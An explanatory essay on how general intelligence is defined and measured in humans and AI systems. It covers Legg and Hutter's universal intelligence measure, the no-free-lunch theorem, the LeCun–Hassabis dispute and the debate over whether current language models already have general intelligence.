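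The *ADELE technical blog* replies more boldly that all cognitive tasks have something in common, so a moderate number of basic abilities may apply to people, animals and machines. Zhou and colleagues' predictions give this some support. Ratings on their 18 scales predict well which new questions a model will fail, which they should not do if the scales divided AI abilities wrongly. They also tried smaller sets of scales and other classifications, and none predicted as well.

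But good predictions don't show that 18 is the right number of abilities. Prunty and colleagues started with a different list of 18 and had two AI models rate about 19,500 questions on how much they demanded each ability. The models' ratings did not agree for attention and for remembering to do things later, so the researchers dropped those two abilities. They merged the other 16 into eight groups because questions that demanded one ability usually demanded others too. The abilities within a group may still be distinct, but these questions could not separate them.

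The predictions also concern language models, so they don't show that the same scales work for people. The attempt to tie the scales to the world population gives mixed evidence on this. The estimated share of people who succeed fell steeply as the rated demand for knowledge rose, but it hardly changed with the rated demand for spatial reasoning. Either the ratings don't capture what makes spatial questions hard for people, or the tests, which contained only text, had too few hard spatial questions to tell. Prunty and colleagues suggest giving people a selection of the rated questions, which would show directly whether the same ratings predict human and AI mistakes.

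## Intelligence averaged over all tasks, and the dispute over whether humans have general intelligence

Ability profiles still depend on which abilities and tasks somebody chooses. One way to avoid choosing is to include every task a computer could run. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter turned this idea into a formula in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). The formula doesn't refer to people, so in principle it could show that we are less general than we suppose.

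### A score over every computable task

Legg and Hutter compared many definitions of intelligence and summarised them in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent can be a program or a person pressing keys. An environment responds to each of the agent's actions with an observation and a reward. In one of their simple environments, the agent earns a reward each time its action differs from its previous one. Nobody explains this rule, so the agent has to learn it from the rewards, much as players of ARC-AGI-3 learn the rules of a game.

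The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program for it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count much more than complicated ones.

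Infinitely many environments can't all have the same weight, because the total would be infinite. Legg and Hutter favoured simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If an intelligence test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but anyone who answered 58 would be marked wrong. Legg and Hutter wanted their measure to reward agents, on average, for using Occam's razor.

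*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to define intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the definition. The razor is advice about what to believe, and it doesn't obviously imply that success in a simple environment should count for more than success in a complicated one.

By this measure, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess against Garry Kasparov, has very low intelligence. Deep Blue could only play chess, which is just one environment, and the program that describes chess is long enough to give it a small weight. Legg and Hutter consider this the right result. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reprogrammed it.

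They were less sure about people. People should do well in very simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from our own senses, so they suggested that people might not score very high compared with some learning programs. As with Chollet's formula, nobody can calculate the scores exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes it hard to build a practical test from the formula.

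### How the reference machine changes the ranking

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter's formula therefore requires a reference machine, a particular idealised computer that runs the programs. Suppose there are only two environments, the alternating game and a maze. On one machine the game's program is 3 bits long and the maze's is 6 bits, which gives them weights of 1/8 and 1/64. On a second machine the lengths, and therefore the weights, are swapped.

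| | Reward in game | Reward in maze | Score on first machine | Score on second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.114 | 0.027 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.078 | 0.133 |

Agent A is more intelligent on the first machine and agent B on the second. Each environment's complexity differs by only 3 bits between the machines, but that changes its weight by a factor of eight.

A well-known theorem shows that switching reference machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, however complicated the environment is. That difference is negligible relative to the length of a very long program, but it still matters for the ranking of agents because each bit added to K halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter knew that the ranking could change, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the reference machine was simple.

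Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large the effect could be for AIXI, an idealised agent that gets the highest possible score if the formula uses AIXI's own reference machine. They imagined an environment in which an agent that makes the same first move as AIXI gets no reward from then on, and an agent that makes any other first move gets the maximum reward for ever. They then chose a reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight. If the environment has 99.9% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001 and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. Every other environment keeps a thousandth of its former weight, as if its program were about 10 bits longer.

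This is adversarial filtering with AIXI as the filter model. Leike and Hutter also proved that for any agent a computer can run, some reference machine brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum, even if the agent does nothing. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. Machines not designed to favour an agent might give much more similar intelligence scores. But researchers have not found a convincing rule for identifying natural machines. One proposal requires that the chosen machine and a standard machine can each simulate the other with a short program, but someone then has to choose the standard machine.

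The choice of programming language could affect a comparison between people and AI even if nobody chose it to favour either side. A language with built-in commands for solid objects and gravity would make environments like ours short to describe, so people would score higher. A language built around operations on text might favour language models.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem implies

The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, seems to rule out general intelligence. Roughly, the theorem is that no method does better on average than any other if all possible problems count equally.

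Suppose two programs have seen the binary digits 1, 1, 1, 1 and have to predict the next one. The first predicts 1 because the pattern has held so far, and the second predicts 0 for the same reason. If all five-digit sequences are equally likely, 1 and 0 are equally likely to come next, so each program is right half the time. If such patterns continue 90% of the time, the first program is right 90% of the time and the second 10%.

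The theorem shows that a learner needs some assumption about which problems are likely, but not that the learner has to be narrow. The assumption that simple patterns tend to continue is useful in physics, farming and chess, so a learner that relies on it could do well at all three. Most of the problems in the theorem's average are pure noise, from which nobody could learn anything. *Universal Intelligence* rejects the objection for a similar reason, since its formula doesn't give all environments the same weight.

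### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 two of the best-known people in AI disagreed in public about whether human intelligence is general. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes the exchange. LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that people only seem general to themselves. For example, we are bad at chess because we don't have enough memory to search through many possible lines of play. He had already called human intelligence "quite specialized" in a talk in Paris, according to Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*

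Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he argued that the brain, like today's large AI models, is approximately a Turing machine, the theoretical model of an all-purpose computer. Given enough time, memory and data, he said, such a system could in theory learn anything computable.

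This argument proves too little, because a cheap laptop is also approximately a Turing machine, and with unlimited time and memory it could run any program, including one more intelligent than any person. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran noted in a later discussion that a universal Turing machine usually runs another machine's program much more slowly than that machine does, which could make it much less intelligent. Legg and Hutter similarly argue that succeeding in the very long run may take little intelligence, because an agent could try a vast number of solutions.

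Hassabis's better argument was that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. These inventions are evidence of what people have done within human lifetimes, not of what they could do with unlimited time. They show that human abilities extend far beyond the tasks that shaped them, but not how far those abilities extend beyond the tasks people have thought of.

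### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

LeCun and three other researchers argued the opposing view two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They accept that the two terms differ but say that people have neither kind of intelligence. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, they argue, our limited memory, time and attention let us handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They say we feel general because we can't perceive our own blind spots.

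The fraction is certainly tiny. There are 2^(2^100) rules that give a yes or no answer to every string of 100 bits, and nearly all have no pattern, so following one would mean storing about 10³⁰ separate answers. No brain or existing computer could do this. If failing at nearly all of these problems makes people specialised, every possible machine is specialised too, and the word no longer distinguishes Kasparov from Deep Blue.

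Their more concrete example is Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player ever. They argue that Carlsen isn't objectively good at chess, only good for a human, because programs that play far better are easy to write. The example shows that people can't adapt to every task at a high level. But they infer a lack of generality from failure on one selected task, as ARC Prize does with AI.

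They also criticise existing definitions of AGI. A useful definition, they argue, should describe something achievable, be consistent and let researchers measure progress. They reject the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which is based on a well-educated adult, as inconsistent because it treats human abilities as general. They reject OpenAI's definition as impossible to assess because testing a system against it would require an ever-growing set of tests.

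In place of AGI they propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). A system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed people at any task they can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new skills. This resembles Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill, but they reject his view that researchers should use people as the standard.

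Yet their definition also uses people as a standard. A system doesn't have SAI if there is even one human task at which it can't learn to outperform people. This is stricter than the criterion of no remaining gap, because matching people isn't enough. The definition in the paper's abstract is less strict and mentions only important tasks.

They leave "useful" undefined and say that their argument doesn't depend on the definition, but the ranking of systems may. If one AI learns chemistry quickly and law slowly, and another does the reverse, we can't say which adapts faster until we decide how much each subject counts.

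The paper also argues that specialised systems will outperform general ones. If a system spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, it has almost none for each. The paper's example is AlphaFold, which predicted the shapes of proteins far better than earlier methods because its developers designed it only for that task. On this view, a system that both predicts protein shapes and folds laundry will probably not match the best specialist at either.

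But tasks can share knowledge, as arithmetic helps with both accounting and physics, and the paper accepts that learning several related tasks together can improve performance. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, has both solved a long-standing problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. The paper also allows that a broad system might match a specialist by dividing itself into specialised parts. That would count as specialisation, so it is hard to say what result would count against the prediction.

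### A test for people to fail

Suppose an AI designed a test by ARC Prize's method with the roles reversed. It tries many tasks, keeps only those that at least two of ten AI models can do, and prefers those that people fail. The test might include multiplying ten-digit numbers in a second, beating a grandmaster at chess and answering detailed questions about a long book after one minute with it. The AI panel scores 100% by construction, while most people score close to zero. The AI could then claim that people will lack general intelligence for as long as such tasks exist.

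People would object that the test rewards speed and memory, and they might ask for a calculator and more time with the book. Defenders of AI could object in the same way to tests that people pass, since much of GPT-5.6 Sol's trouble with ARC-AGI-3 came from software that deleted its reasoning. Some failures would disappear under fairer conditions, but no person has been able to beat the best chess programs, even with extensive training.

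Leike and Hutter proved that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some, so neither humans nor AI can outperform the other across all computable tasks. Suppose a person and an AI start some task with the same two moves, and then the person presses left and the AI presses right. Some environment responds to the first two moves exactly as this one did, then gives the maximum reward forever to any agent that pressed left and nothing to any that pressed right. The person does better there, however capable the AI is, and the AI does better in an environment with those rewards reversed. For the same reason, even an agent that does nothing outperforms AIXI in some environments.

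ARC Prize avoids this problem by counting only tasks that people find easy. This excludes a task that rewards pressing left, because nobody could work out in advance that left was the right choice. The criterion therefore makes sense only because it is restricted to tasks that suit humans, and that restriction needs a justification.

ARC Prize justifies testing AI on human tasks by arguing that the human mind is the only proof that general intelligence is possible. This is a good reason to start with human tasks, but it doesn't explain why tasks that only machines can do shouldn't count. A practical justification is that we want to know when AI could do our jobs. In that case, tests should consist of the work people do, and ARC's coloured-grid puzzles matter only if they predict how well AI will do that work.

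People and AI systems also operate in the same world. Objects, causes and other people's intentions matter in a great many of its tasks, whereas Leike and Hutter's contrived environments don't occur in it. A machine that didn't understand objects, causes or intentions would have a serious weakness by any reasonable standard. But this only justifies giving extra weight to common tasks, and machines are better than people at some of those, such as searching a million documents.

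The most convincing justification for testing AI on tasks people find easy would be evidence that performance on those tasks predicts performance on many others. If systems that fail them also learn other tasks slowly, the chosen tasks deserve special weight, whoever designed them. The reversed test, made of tasks that are easy for computers and hard for people, would have to meet the same standard. Its multiplication questions would fail to do so, because a pocket calculator would get them all right and can do almost nothing else.

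### Whether current models already have general intelligence

In February 2026, *Nature* published a Comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who argued that current language models already have general intelligence. (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen who ran the Turing test experiment with Jones.) They start from a common definition, that a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and ask what we require of individual people before we say they have it.

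Erika Johnson, in an article for the University of California, reports the argument that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every subject, a human-like mind or superhuman ability. No individual has mastered every subject, and no person can control eight arms independently, as an octopus can. On this view, a model's false statements shouldn't disqualify it, because people have false memories. Nor should the lack of a working body, because Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

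Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three levels: ordinary conversation, expert work such as winning gold medals in olympiads, and revolutionary scientific discovery. They judge that the best models have reached the first two, and few people ever reach the third. They conclude that if individual people have general intelligence, these models do too.

This is a strong reply to anyone who denies that a model has general intelligence because it lacks one ability, since the same rule would exclude every individual person. It is weaker against someone who doubts that people have general intelligence. Easwaran raised this objection in the replies to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. He quoted the passage in which the Comment openly assumes that people have general intelligence, and recommended Legg and Hutter for the best case that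 intelligence can be universal.

In another reply on Daily Nous, Daniel Story found that Chen and colleagues are inconsistent, because they define general intelligence by what humans can do but dismiss the demand for a body as bias in favour of humans. If controlling one's movements is a cognitive task, a model without a body fails part of the definition. Chen and colleagues could answer that a model only has to do "almost all" such tasks, but then they would need to say how to count them. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that they slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that many people use for something more specific.

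Several critics deny that good answers are enough to show intelligence. The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued, also on Daily Nous, that a big enough table of stored answers could pass any typed test without being intelligent. Legg and Hutter had responded to this argument in 2007, saying they didn't care how a machine worked if it could succeed in a huge range of environments. Their position is reasonable for a measure of usefulness, but Maudlin was asking what we can infer about the mind behind the answers.

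He argued that knowing how a system came to exist is proper evidence, not bias. Suppose 90% of intelligent test-takers would pass an exam, but only 5% of unintelligent ones would. A pass then multiplies the odds that someone is intelligent by 18. If the unintelligent ones have trained on similar questions and half of them would pass, it multiplies the odds by only 1.8. This is a good reason to demand more evidence from models than from people, but models' behaviour is still evidence. Training on similar questions also can't explain how a model solves a problem that nobody had solved before.

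Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in *Nature*, argues that what we know about how language models generate text already explains their behaviour, so we needn't suppose that they understand anything. But neuroscience may one day explain everything people say, and that wouldn't show that people lack understanding. The explanation for models is also far from complete. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the Comment, says in Johnson's article that we don't know in detail how the models' abilities emerged.

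In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Gary Marcus objects that much of the case for AGI's arrival rests on benchmarks, which test particular abilities under controlled conditions. *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* similarly warns against confusing success at individual tasks, even open problems in mathematics, with intelligence as a whole. Both are right that no list of successes proves generality. But we also judge people's intelligence by what they do on particular occasions, so critics who want a different kind of evidence should say what it is.

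The objection about learning is harder to answer. Children learn to talk from far less language than models need. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level is as good as one who took a year. The two are equally skilled at chess, but most people would say the one who took a year learned better, and anyone who defines intelligence as the ability to learn would call that player more intelligent. Elisa Freschi, another critic on Daily Nous, thinks the huge difference in data suggests that a child recognises patterns differently from a language model.

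Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini models, has a similar reservation. According to The Decoder, he said that he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, but that they still can't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. The claim about breakthroughs is hard to defend now that AI systems have solved well-known open problems in mathematics. The claim about learning matters for Chen and colleagues' comparison, because we judge people partly by what they could learn. An accountant who has never cooked could become a competent cook in a few months. A language model can pick up a good deal within one conversation, but its developers usually have to retrain it to make a lasting change. If we credit that improvement to the developers, as Chollet does with chess programs, the model is less like the accountant than we would think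 from its test scores.
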